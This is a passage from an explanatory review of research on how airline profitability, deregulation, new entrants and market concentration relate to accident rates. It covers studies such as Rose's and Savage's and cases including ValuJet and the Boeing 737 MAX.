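Another problem makes the link between profit and safety look weaker than it is. An airline that skimps on maintenance saves money at once but may not have an accident until later, so it looks both profitable and safe for a while, and an accident the next year follows a year of high profits. According to *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011), a Canadian team led by Georges Dionne thought the operating margin was the wrong measure of financial health for this reason. Some of the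 airlines that looked healthy in Rose's data may have been skimping in this way, in which case real prosperity does more for safety than her estimate suggests.

### Small airlines and large ones

Rose also divided the airlines by size. The six large ones were American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir. The 15 small ones included Midway, Air Florida and all the Alaskan and Hawaiian airlines, and the other 14 were medium-sized. The table shows the changes in accidents and incidents associated with a five-point rise in margin in each group, calculated from her coefficients with airline fixed effects. The accident figures cover 1957–86, and the incident figures cover 26 of the airlines in 1981–86.

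| Size | Flights a year | Change in accidents | 95% range for accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 13% fewer | 21% fewer to 5% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | 9% fewer | 14% fewer to 3% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 3% fewer | 9% fewer to 2% more | 4% more |

The accident figures suggest that profit matters most at small airlines, but they don't prove it, because the ranges overlap and a statistical test could not rule out that the effect was the same in all three groups. The data for large airlines are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect as big as the one at medium-sized airlines. Size by itself made no clear difference. At a profit margin of zero, large airlines had about as many accidents per flight as medium-sized ones under similar operating conditions.

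For incidents, the differences between the groups are statistically significant, and the sign is reversed for the large airlines, which had more reported incidents after more profitable years. Rose describes this result as one about reporting rates, and it is at least as likely that these airlines reported more of their incidents as that they became more dangerous. Small airlines also reported more incidents when they had more working capital or could cover their interest payments more easily, the opposite of what one would expect if financial strength made them safer.

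The incident results may also be less certain than they look. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and it overstates the precision of the results if the counts vary more than that. Rose checked this assumption for accidents and found no problem. Pérez-Granja and colleagues found that incidents in their later data varied more than the assumption allows. If that was already true in the 1980s, Rose's standard errors for incidents are too small.

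Rose offers several explanations for the size difference, if it is real. Large airlines can borrow more easily or draw on bigger reserves, so one bad year need not affect maintenance. They also make so many flights that their accident records are a better measure of how safe they are, and the FAA may watch them more closely. The first explanation fits the theory that poor firms are dangerous because they are short of cash.

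Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a staff report for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), makes the related point that if FAA inspectors give extra attention to airlines in financial trouble, they weaken the link between finances and accidents, which is arguably their job. Any such effect probably comes from inspections or the threat of grounding, since the fines are small. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, calculated that the FAA's average fine from 1990 to 2006 was about $25,000, and found no sign that fines reduced later accidents or incidents.

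Even the small airlines in this comparison were fairly big businesses. Rose left out commuter airlines, which flew smaller planes on short routes, because she had no reliable accounts for them. Her explanations would apply even more strongly to those airlines. A 1972 NTSB study of air taxis and commuter airlines concluded that their safety was "very closely related" to their finances.

### Other samples and other measures

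Devra Golbe (1986) had found no such link. She compared 11 trunk airlines, the big carriers that dominated the main domestic routes under regulation, over 1963–66 and 1967–70. According to Rose's review, the more profitable of these airlines had more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with Rose's results, because she found no clear effect for the largest airlines.

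William Evans (1989) studied a much larger group than Rose did, 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987. Rose describes his figures as nearly identical to her main estimate but less precise. However, Evans used profit margins from the same year as the accidents, so his result could partly reflect accidents reducing profits.

*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) extended the data to 2002 and also found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines, especially among smaller regional ones. This supports the size finding, but the two studies are not independent, because Raghavan and Rhoades's data start in 1955 and cover all of Rose's period.

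*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) examined debt as well as profit at Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. Its main measure was the ratio of debt to equity (what would be left for the owners after the airline had paid its debts). Funari explains that this measure separates healthy airlines, which may borrow to invest, from airlines with negative equity, whose debts exceed their assets and which are probably borrowing to cover losses. She reads the results as confirming that distressed airlines have more accidents, while Phillips and Sertsios call the results mixed.

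Reviewers disagree about what the Canadian study found on profit and accidents at small airlines. Groff reports that higher profits at these airlines went with more accidents, "directly contradicting" Rose. Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that higher profits went with fewer accidents, most strongly at small airlines. Given this disagreement, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence for either view. The reviewers do agree that airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents.

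A bond rating is a judgment of how likely a company is to repay its lenders in the future, whereas profits and debts describe its past. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, used bond ratings to predict mishaps (accidents and incidents) at US airlines. A rating one full letter grade higher was associated with a 10% lower probability of a mishap.

Only the largest airlines issue bonds, so this is evidence of a link among the companies for which Rose found none. But Noronha and Singal could not use airline fixed effects, because bond ratings seldom change, and instead compared airlines with one another. Phillips and Sertsios object that good management may explain both better ratings and fewer accidents. The case that money itself improves safety at large airlines therefore remains weak.

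Funari's own study is closer to Rose's in design. She followed 98 US airlines from 1990 to 2006, controlling for lasting differences between airlines and for each airline's trend, and found that accidents and incidents became more frequent as an airline approached bankruptcy. She also found that injuries fell after passengers sued. Ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later. But lawsuits also cost airlines money, and some of this benefit may be lost if they push a weak airline closer to bankruptcy.

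### Airlines close to their profit targets

All these studies assume that more profit always pushes safety in the same direction. Peter Madsen (2013), a management researcher at Brigham Young University, thought this might be why their results conflicted. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), he started from the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge their results against a target instead of simply trying to earn as much as possible. A manager just below or just above the target has the most to gain from a small saving.

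Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was very close to its target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. He found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents. He doesn't think managers consciously trade safety for better financial results, but he notes that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it.

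If Madsen is right, a straight-line analysis like Rose's would give different results for different groups of airlines. Higher profits would go with fewer accidents in a group where most airlines were above their profit targets, and with more accidents in a group where most were below them.

Madsen's finding is hard to reconcile with the theory that failing firms gamble, which predicts that the airlines in the worst trouble are the most dangerous. It also seems to conflict with Funari's result, which comes from much the same airlines in the same years. The two results may be compatible, because Madsen describes performance relative to an airline's own recent past. An airline that has lost money for years may expect to lose money again, so it can be close to both its target and bankruptcy. Conversely, a rich airline that has one terrible year will be far below its target but in no danger of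 failing.

Few outsiders know what profit an airline's managers are aiming for, so any study of this kind has to infer the target, and the result depends on inferring it correctly. Another possible reason that airlines far below target have fewer accidents is that bad results attract inspectors or frighten managers into being careful.

### Results from after 1990

Much of Rose's evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when the government still set fares and flying was far more dangerous. She analysed the ten years before deregulation and the years after it separately. Higher margins were associated with lower accident rates in both periods, but each period had fewer accidents to analyse, so the standard errors doubled.

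In the newest US study, higher profit went with more accidents, the opposite of Rose's result. Pérez-Granja and colleagues applied an ordinary Poisson model with airline fixed effects to 4,355 quarterly observations of accidents. The coefficient on the previous quarter's profit was +0.970, almost exactly Rose's figure with the opposite sign. A five-point rise in profit went with about 5% more accidents, compared with about 5% fewer in Rose's data. Pérez-Granja and colleagues divided profit by costs instead of revenue, but that slight difference can't explain the reversal.

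They argue that the ordinary model is unsuitable because airlines had no accidents in about nine out of ten quarters. They prefer a zero-inflated model, which assumes that in some quarters an airline is certain to have no accident, while in others it may have none, one or several. The model estimates how profit affects both the chance that a quarter is of the first kind and the expected number of accidents in the second kind.

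Both effects were positive. Profitable airlines were more likely to be in the group with no accidents, but outside that group they could expect more accidents than less profitable airlines. The authors take the second result to mean that a profitable airline that has had one accident is more likely to have another in the same quarter. This interpretation goes too far, because many quarters outside that group also had no accident. It would also apply to very few events, since only 8% of the quarters with an accident had more than one.

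The middle two quarters of airlines ranked by profit had more expected accidents than the most and least profitable quarters. This resembles Madsen's pattern. But the expected number of accidents also depends on how much an airline flies, so the middle quarters may simply contain bigger airlines.

This study should not overturn Rose's, for two reasons. First, Rose assumed that an airline with twice as many flights will have twice as many accidents, other things equal. In the newer Poisson model, doubling the number of flights raises expected accidents by only about 25%, which is hard to believe. Second, neglected maintenance may take longer than three months to cause an accident, so comparing accidents with the previous quarter's profit may largely miss that effect. A very profitable quarter may instead be one in which planes and crews were stretched. If so, a busy season could raise risk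 in the short run even if steady profits lower it over several years.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues also found that accidents at more profitable airlines killed fewer people, but only 11 airlines in their sample had any deaths. They found no link between profit and incidents.

International evidence gives more support to the view that money improves safety. Fardnia and colleagues (2020) studied 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009. Khadivar and colleagues, whose team includes Fardnia, report that the more profitable airlines in that study had significantly fewer accidents. However, airlines in rich countries also tend to have better airports and stricter regulators, and *Flying safe* found that both are linked to safety.

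### What weak airlines cut

If a shortage of money causes accidents, it must be because airlines stop buying or doing something that prevents them. In the studies above, Rose and others mostly did not examine what airlines cut, because they lacked good data on safety spending.

Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) tried to fill the gap with US data from 1991 to 2008. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, the three researchers modelled an airline's finances as affecting accidents through its investment in safety. Airlines that invested more had fewer accidents, and airlines increased their investment after having accidents. The researchers found no direct link between finances and accidents.

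This is roughly what one would expect if money matters only when an airline spends it on safety. It also shows why a simple comparison of spending and accidents can mislead. If airlines spend more after a crash, high spending will often accompany a bad record. That may be why Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no link between maintenance costs and accidents. Groff adds that maintenance costs may rise only because the fleet is wearing out.

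The lack of a direct link could also be due to a poor measure of financial health. Wang and colleagues used Altman's Z-score, which combines several figures from a company's accounts to predict bankruptcy. Phillips and Sertsios found that the Z-score predicted airline bankruptcies much less accurately than a measure based on share prices and debt. They attribute this to the growth of aircraft leasing, which changed what the accounting ratios mean.

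Phillips and Sertsios studied mishandled baggage and delays, which airlines record reliably, at 21 US airlines from 1997 to 2008. They estimated each airline's probability of defaulting on its debts within the next quarter. Since bad service might itself push an airline towards default, they also used the part of that probability that they could predict from how much creditors could recover by selling the airline's property. Lenders will lend more against property that is easy to sell, so airlines with more of it tend to have more debt and a higher risk of default. Phillips and Sertsios argue that having such property has no other effect on mishandled baggage or delays.

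Service got worse as the risk of default rose, then improved once an airline entered bankruptcy, compared with distressed airlines that were not yet bankrupt. In the United States, a bankrupt airline usually keeps flying while a court supervises its reorganisation. It can postpone most payments to its creditors and may obtain new loans. Its managers must convince a judge that the business can survive, and creditors who expect to become its owners want it to keep its customers.

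This shows that being poor is not enough to make an airline cut quality, since bankrupt airlines are poor too. It doesn't show whether distressed airlines cut quality because they had run out of cash or because their shareholders had little left to lose, since bankruptcy eases both problems. It suspends payments, and it gives the people in charge a reason to care about the airline's future.

Airlines may not treat safety the way they treat baggage. Phillips and Sertsios left out accidents because they are so rare, but cite earlier research that found service quality and safety to be highly correlated. Inspections are more tempting to cut than baggage service because a skipped inspection may stay hidden for years, while a passenger notices a lost bag the same day. On the other hand, the FAA regulates maintenance, and the law sets no comparable minimum standard for punctuality. Funari's finding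 that accidents and incidents rise before bankruptcy suggests that at least some distressed airlines also let safety decline.

### Whether inspectors can use the link

In December 2005 a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost its right wing just after taking off from Miami, and all 20 people aboard died. The airline's maintenance programme had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing. Groff wrote his report after this crash, when members of the NTSB asked how well the FAA oversees airlines in financial trouble.

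An analyst at the Department of Transportation, which checks whether airlines are financially fit to fly, had already learned that Chalk's was cancelling flights for maintenance and sending the passengers to another carrier, which was against the rules. The analyst asked the FAA's inspector about the airline's safety record. The analyst postponed a decision after hearing the answer, knowing that a buyer might soon take over. The FAA did not change its inspection programme for the airline.

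Groff nevertheless doubts that inspectors could spot dangerous airlines from their accounts. An airline that trains its pilots more thoroughly will have higher costs and lower profits, and one that flies more may earn more while exposing itself to more risk. The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but gave it up because it could not defend the ratings. The effect Rose found is also so small that it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular airline will have an accident next year.

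The link can still help in deciding where to send inspectors. Rose suggested that the FAA could direct extra effort to smaller airlines, whose safety seemed to depend more on their profits. Madsen would direct it to airlines that are close to their financial goals. The FAA moved towards watching what airlines do when money is short. Under guidance it issued in 2006, inspectors score an airline partly on whether it is putting off spending on equipment or training, selling assets such as spare parts, or losing valuable suppliers. They must review the airline's risks if its total score is bad enough.

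## Deregulation, new airlines and market concentration in air travel

Deregulation could have made flying more dangerous even if it had not affected airlines' profits. It brought in inexperienced airlines, encouraged the use of small propeller planes on routes that jets had served, and gave inspectors many more companies to watch. The industry-wide accident record reflects all of these changes together.

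### The trend before and after 1978

On most measures, flying kept getting safer after deregulation. Rose cites Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989), who calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Flying had already been getting safer for decades, so the test is whether deregulation slowed the improvement.

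Rose fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1990 and found no statistically significant break from it after 1978. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1990) reached the same conclusion using passenger deaths per mile flown. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated both tests with data up to 1996 and again found no break.

He then fitted a trend to 1960–78 alone and extended it to 1996. Deaths per mile stayed close to the trend line until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per flight levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above the line. *Aviation Safety* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also describes the accident rate as roughly constant over the previous two decades.

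The tests probably disagree because they start in different years. Accidents per flight fell by 0.4% a year in the 1950s, 5.6% in the 1960s and 8.2% in the 1970s, so a trend line that starts in 1960 is steeper than one that starts in the mid-1950s. The steeper trend is also harder to match. If the rate had kept falling as fast as in the 1970s, the 1996 rate would have been a quarter of the 1980 rate.

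Savage thinks the rate levelled off because safety technology stopped advancing. Jets and better air traffic control had brought the big gains of the 1960s, and in 1996 airlines still relied on the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980. Airlines might have had more cash for new planes under continued regulation, but he doubts they would have bought them much sooner. The old jets worked well, fuel was getting cheaper, and experts disagreed about whether newer models were any safer. Deaths per mile kept falling partly because the average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles and most of the danger is in take-off and landing.

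Some of the studies that found no effect of deregulation on safety were unlikely to detect one. McKenzie and Shughart (1987), in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, expected deregulation to increase deaths, but found no effect in data for 1972–86, when yearly deaths ranged from 7 to 460. They also found no link between the number of deaths and the number of miles flown. Other things equal, more flying must lead to more deaths, so data that can't reveal that link can't rule out a modest effect of deregulation either.

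The causes of accidents are more informative. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn (1989), whose study Rose reviews, found that this share shrank. From 1970–78 to 1979–85, the overall accident rate at established jet airlines fell by 54%, while the rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%.

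Airlines did cut back on some maintenance after deregulation. In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, Kennet (1993) found that they ran jet engines longer between major overhauls, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often. He suggests that airlines timed their overhauls better and perhaps improved the work itself. Kennet's *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994) models an airline as weighing the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure. The model fits the engine records after deregulation but not before, perhaps because regulated airlines had less reason to economise. Spending less on maintenance therefore doesn't always make flying more dangerous. However, Kennet had the histories of only 42 engines, so he could have missed a small rise in failures.

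Pilots were much more worried than you would expect from these figures. In a 1986 survey by their union, which Savage admits is not an unbiased source, half said deregulation had greatly affected safety. 10% said their airline frequently pressed them to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% said this sometimes happened. Pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to believe that deregulation had harmed safety.

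Yet the early 1980s were some of the safest years on record. Savage thinks the industry may have been lucky. He also suggests that an airline close to bankruptcy may still have the well-trained crews and well-kept planes it paid for in better years.

### Deaths in the air and on the road

Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air but prevented 200 to 300 on the roads, because cheaper flights led people to fly instead of drive. The table shows how he reached these figures.

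| Change | Basis of the estimate | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | 145,000 flights a year, with 50% more risk than on established airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | 960,000 flights a year by recently bankrupt airlines, with 14.8% more risk | +2.5 |
| Commuter planes in place of jets | 8.5 to 20 million passengers a year on riskier planes | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | 2.2% fewer miles travelled by car | −205 to −307 |

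For the first two rows, he multiplied the number of flights by the average of 17.7 deaths per million flights in 1992–96, and then by the extra risk. For new airlines this gives

$$0.145 \times 17.7 \times 0.5 \approx 1.3.$$

The 14.8% is Rose's estimate, from her study of profit and accidents, for an airline whose margin is two standard deviations below average.

The largest item for air travel concerns small towns. After deregulation, many lost their jet service and got commuter airlines instead, which flew smaller planes more often. Savage multiplied the number of passengers affected by the difference in risk between the two kinds of plane. He adjusted for commuter flights making fewer stops, which meant fewer take-offs and landings per trip. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many passengers would otherwise have flown by jet.

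Safety improved most in commuter flying. In the late 1970s it was at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline, but by the mid-1990s the risk per passenger was about 46% higher. The FAA introduced stricter rules on pilot training, maintenance and equipment in 1978, and growing traffic led commuter airlines to replace piston-engine planes with larger turboprops. Deregulation moved some passengers to more dangerous planes, but it probably also helped make those planes safer.

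The estimate for roads comes from Savage and Lance Bylow's statistical model of car travel between cities. They calculated that deregulation cut air fares by 8.6% and increased the number of flights by 6.7%, and that this reduced driving by 2.2%. They then adjusted for the kinds of road involved and for air travelers' tendency to be safer drivers than average.

This estimate depends on several assumptions, but it is not the highest. Richard McKenzie and John Warner (1988) put the number of road deaths prevented at about 1,700 a year. Rose found this implausible because it would mean that former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel. She notes that an effect a fifth as large would still save more than 300 lives a year.

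Deregulation therefore probably saved lives overall. But fewer people died on the roads because flights were cheaper, which isn't evidence of how carefully airlines behaved. Only the first two rows of the table concern weaker or less experienced operators, and together they account for fewer than four additional deaths a year. Both figures are crude. The figure for new airlines assumes that 50% more accidents and incidents meant 50% more deaths per flight, although most of those accidents and incidents killed nobody.

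### The record of new airlines

Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines in 1982–85 on maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near collisions and accidents. They found no sign that the entrants were worse, and weak evidence that the entrants spent relatively more on maintenance. William Evans (1989) found that entrants had fewer than half as many accidents per flight as comparable established airlines.

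Barnett and Higgins looked at deaths and found a much less comforting result. From 1979 to 1986, the risk of dying was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, which is more than thirteen times as high. But the new airlines had only three crashes that killed passengers, each on a different airline, and that is too few to show how large the difference really was. If fatal crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a count of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

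Both findings could be right, because most accidents are not fatal. Rose found that airlines with more experience had fewer fatal accidents and incidents, but not clearly fewer accidents overall. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million flights at new entrants and 0.16 at big established airlines. Inexperience may therefore matter most in emergencies where people die.

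The results also depend on which airlines count as new. Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new, though it had flown within Texas for years before it could cross state lines. They classed Pacific Southwest, which had a similar history in California, as established. They also classed Continental and Braniff as new because both had come back from bankruptcy.

By the 1990s, newer entrants had replaced most of the first ones. Savage compared these newer entrants with other airlines in 1991–95. The table shows events per 100,000 flights.

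| Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Near collisions | Pilot deviations from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| Larger commuter airlines | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |

Savage found that new airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents than established ones, but that their pilots broke the rules less often. New airlines may have had more near collisions because they flew in busier airspace. Savage did not control for such differences in what he calls a quick analysis. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) gives his result some support. It found that new airlines had more accidents on average in their first five years than established ones, and that the FAA took more enforcement action against them. GAO added that this did not mean new airlines were unsafe.

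The new airlines may look worse partly because their group no longer included the most successful entrants. Savage counted Southwest and America West as established airlines because they had by then become two of the largest in the country. Such a comparison will tend to make newcomers look bad if the well-run ones survive long enough to be counted as established.

Weak oversight can't easily explain why the second group did worse, because oversight was weak in the early 1980s too. The number of large airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. In 1987 GAO reported that the FAA had prioritized certifying new airlines over properly inspecting existing ones.

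### ValuJet

ValuJet is the best-known case of a new airline that grew too fast for anyone to supervise it properly. It began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two old DC-9s, and by the spring of 1996 it had about fifty planes. It kept costs low partly by paying other companies to do its heavy maintenance.

There were warnings before the crash. In June 1995 an engine broke apart as a ValuJet plane was taking off, starting a fire that destroyed the plane, although everyone got out. ValuJet had bought the engine second-hand from Turkish Airlines, whose mechanics had not inspected it properly. According to *Time*, an FAA manager called in early 1996 for a review of ValuJet's authorisation to fly, but said his report was ignored. Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996) quotes an FAA analysis of low-cost airlines from 2 May, which found that ValuJet "dominates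 the accident data".

Nine days later, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The plane's hold contained oxygen generators, canisters that produce oxygen and a lot of heat when triggered. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed them from other ValuJet planes. Workers had packed them in cardboard boxes without safety caps and wrongly labelled them as empty.

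The NTSB blamed the contractor, SabreTech, for not preparing the canisters properly, the airline, ValuJet, for not supervising SabreTech, and the regulator, the FAA, for not adequately monitoring either company. The FAA had also failed to carry out a 1988 NTSB recommendation on fire protection in cargo holds, as Ramon Lopez reported for Flight International.

Commercial pressure at the contractor may have contributed. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that a grand jury accused SabreTech and three employees of putting short-term profit ahead of safety, and accused the maintenance director of pressing workers to skip required steps. A jury later acquitted the director and cleared SabreTech of conspiracy. It convicted the company of other offences, but an appeals court upheld only the conviction for failing to train staff.

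ValuJet was one of the most profitable US airlines in 1995, so an inspector who used low operating margins as a warning sign would have overlooked it. Its rapid growth and dependence on contractors were better warning signs, and the FAA already knew about both. GAO had reported in 1986 that many of the airlines the FAA chose for in-depth inspection contracted out much of their maintenance, had expanded quickly, or had financial and other corporate problems.

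The ValuJet crash killed as many people as Savage's estimate would predict for all new airlines combined over 85 years. The FAA grounded ValuJet in June 1996 but let the airline fly again that autumn. The next year ValuJet bought a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. After the crash, Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, which critics thought had made the agency too friendly to the companies it inspected.

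### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Airlines gain little from being safer than their rivals because, as Savage points out, passengers can't tell the difference. Even after a crash, it may be unclear whether the airline was at fault. Specialists also struggle to rank airlines by safety. In 1988 the GAO concluded that the available data were too poor for a fair comparison.

Airlines also avoid talking about safety. Psychologists have found that people dread air crashes more than almost any other common risk, including handguns and motorcycles. An airline that advertised its low crash rate would remind customers that planes crash, and might lose business for itself and its rivals. Airlines can more easily compete on timetables, legroom and frequent-flier points, which passengers can compare.

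In the worst case, every airline would cut safety to the minimum. Savage doubts that this has happened, because passengers can at least recognise a notoriously bad airline. They can also see differences in safety on some international routes. Barnett (2010) found that the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries, but 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the poorest group of countries.

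Competition puts little pressure on airlines to be safe, so losing a rival removes little of that pressure. Any effect of concentration on safety must therefore come mostly through costs and profits, or through changes in which airlines are flying.

### Market concentration and accidents

Few studies have tested concentration directly. The most thorough is *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022), which covers the whole US industry month by month from June 1990 to December 2014. Stamolampros counted 1,628 accidents and serious incidents, about five in a typical month, and tested whether the number depended on fuel prices, interest rates, stock market volatility, industrial production and the concentration of domestic flights, measured by the HHI.

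Fuel prices had the most striking effect. Leaving out the other variables, the central estimates are

$$\ln E(\text{events}_t) = \dots + 0.826\,\Delta\ln(\text{fuel}_{t-3}) - 2.855\,\Delta\ln(\text{HHI}_t),$$

where $t$ is the month and $\Delta$ means the change from the month before. A 10% rise in the price of fuel was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and incidents, or almost one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also followed by more of them.

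The fuel result is less reliable because it appears only at a delay of three months. When Stamolampros tried other delays, the effect was close to zero at two months, and negative but not significant at one month and with no delay. Airlines may take about three months to react to a price rise, but testing four delays also raises the chance of finding a significant result by luck.

To investigate why costs might affect safety, Stamolampros used violations of workplace health and safety rules as a sign of managers' decisions. Inspectors found more violations at airlines after fuel prices or interest rates rose, and more violations were associated with more accidents. Low staff satisfaction, measured from online reviews, had no clear link with accidents. Stamolampros concludes that managers respond to rising costs by cutting corners. His conclusion assumes that fuel prices and interest rates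 affect accidents only through the decisions that the violations reflect. The violations also concern worker safety rather than aircraft safety.

The coefficient on the HHI is −2.855, with a standard error of 1.520, so a 1% rise in concentration was associated with about 2.8% fewer accidents and incidents in the same month. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.83 to 0.12. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, though it reaches the 5% level in several of the alternative models in his appendix.

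Even if this link is real, it is unlikely to mean that market power makes airlines careful. A merger could hardly improve maintenance or training within a month. The monthly HHI also changes when weak airlines cut flights or shut down, and the industry might then become safer because its most dangerous airlines are flying less. The estimate is also too large to describe the long-run effect of concentration. The HHI ranged from 793 to 1,389 over the period, and a coefficient of −2.855 would imply 80% fewer accidents at the top of that range than at the bottom. Stamolampros tested whether safety violations explain his results for fuel prices and interest rates, but did not do so for the HHI.

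In his doctoral thesis, *Aviation Economics*, Sleiman (2021) used 850 US accidents and incidents from 1995 to 2018 to study whether more people were hurt in each event when the market was more competitive. He measured competition as 10,000 minus the HHI, and controlled for the pilot's experience, the plane's age and weight, and flying conditions. More competition was associated with more injuries per event, a result significant at the 5% level. He suggests that airlines with fewer rivals earn more and spend some of the extra money on safety.

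The size of the effect is hard to believe. An increase in competition of one standard deviation, which is only 147 points on the HHI, was associated with about 450% more injuries. When Sleiman measured competition by the market share outside the eight largest airlines, the figure was about 46%. Most events in his data injured few people or nobody, but the worst injured 265, so a handful of crashes could have produced the result. His model removes differences between years, which leaves only month-to-month changes in competition to explain the injuries. He did not study how often accidents happen, or whether airlines with fewer rivals really spent more on safety.

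Both studies also measure concentration nationally, although airlines compete route by route. But Savage points out that an airline has to choose one level of safety for its whole network, because the same planes and crews fly many routes. A study of single routes would therefore measure competition better but safety worse.

Studies of mergers have mostly looked at fares and service instead of accidents, and their results are mixed. Yongmin Chen and Philip Gayle (2019) found that service quality fell on routes where the merging airlines had competed. Another study found that customers became more satisfied after United merged with Continental in 2010. Fares rose by 7.8% on routes where those two had competed, according to a 2017 study that Sleiman cites. Higher fares lead some passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous, so a merger could make flying slightly safer and still increase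 total deaths.

### American airlines since the mergers

Between 2008 and 2013, Delta merged with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran, and American with US Airways. By 2025, American, Delta, Southwest and United each carried about a sixth of domestic traffic. Together they contribute about 1,100 points to the national HHI, and the smaller airlines bring it to roughly 1,250. That is near the top of the range in Stamolampros's data, but it indicates only a moderately concentrated market by the Department of Justice's standard.

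Alaska Airlines bought Hawaiian in September 2024, but earlier that year a court had stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-cost airline, because it found the deal would harm competition. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025. Blocking a merger can therefore leave a financially weak airline in the market, which may matter if financial distress makes airlines less safe.

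The years after the mergers were very safe. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane flying for Continental crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. For almost sixteen years afterward, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. That period ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter collided with a regional jet flying for American near Washington, killing 67 people. The accident raised questions about helicopter routes and air traffic control more than about how the airline spent its money.

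Fatality rates had already fallen sharply in the decade before the mergers, which makes it harder to credit the mergers with this record. Sleiman attributes the long improvement partly to better aircraft, and partly to airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators sharing data about hazards. Airlines can cooperate in this way whether there are four large ones or twenty. After the Colgan crash, Congress and the FAA also required more experience from new airline pilots and set stricter limits on their working hours.

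### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturing is far more concentrated than air travel. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. The history of the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that even having so few rivals does not relieve the pressure to hurry.

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. But in 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, prepared to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this would be faster and cheaper than developing a new plane.

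The new engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In the original version, a false reading from a single sensor could activate it. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which would have cost its customers money. It promised Southwest a discount of $1m per plane if the training proved necessary, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

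False readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later named Boeing's rush to compete with the new Airbus as one of the causes. Sleiman also blames the FAA for letting Boeing do too much of the plane's certification.

Two firms can compete intensely because every sale that one loses goes to the other. The loss can last for decades, since an airline that switches to Airbus trains its pilots and mechanics on Airbus planes and will probably buy more of them. This case shows that a firm with only one serious rival may still cut corners to keep up, though a single case can't show that two manufacturers are more dangerous than five would be.

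Boeing was also highly profitable, and the crashes and the grounding that followed cost it more than $20bn. The prospect of such a loss can make managers careful only if they recognise the danger, and Boeing's managers badly underestimated how likely the software was to cause a crash.

Much of the penalty came from regulators, who grounded the MAX for twenty months in the United States and longer in some other countries. The earlier case of McDonnell Douglas is similar. Rose reports that its shares fell about 10% in the four days after one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago in 1979, and another 10% when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the FAA did not ground the model, and the shares moved no more than the rest of the market. Rose suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting more to what the FAA might do than to any loss of reputation.

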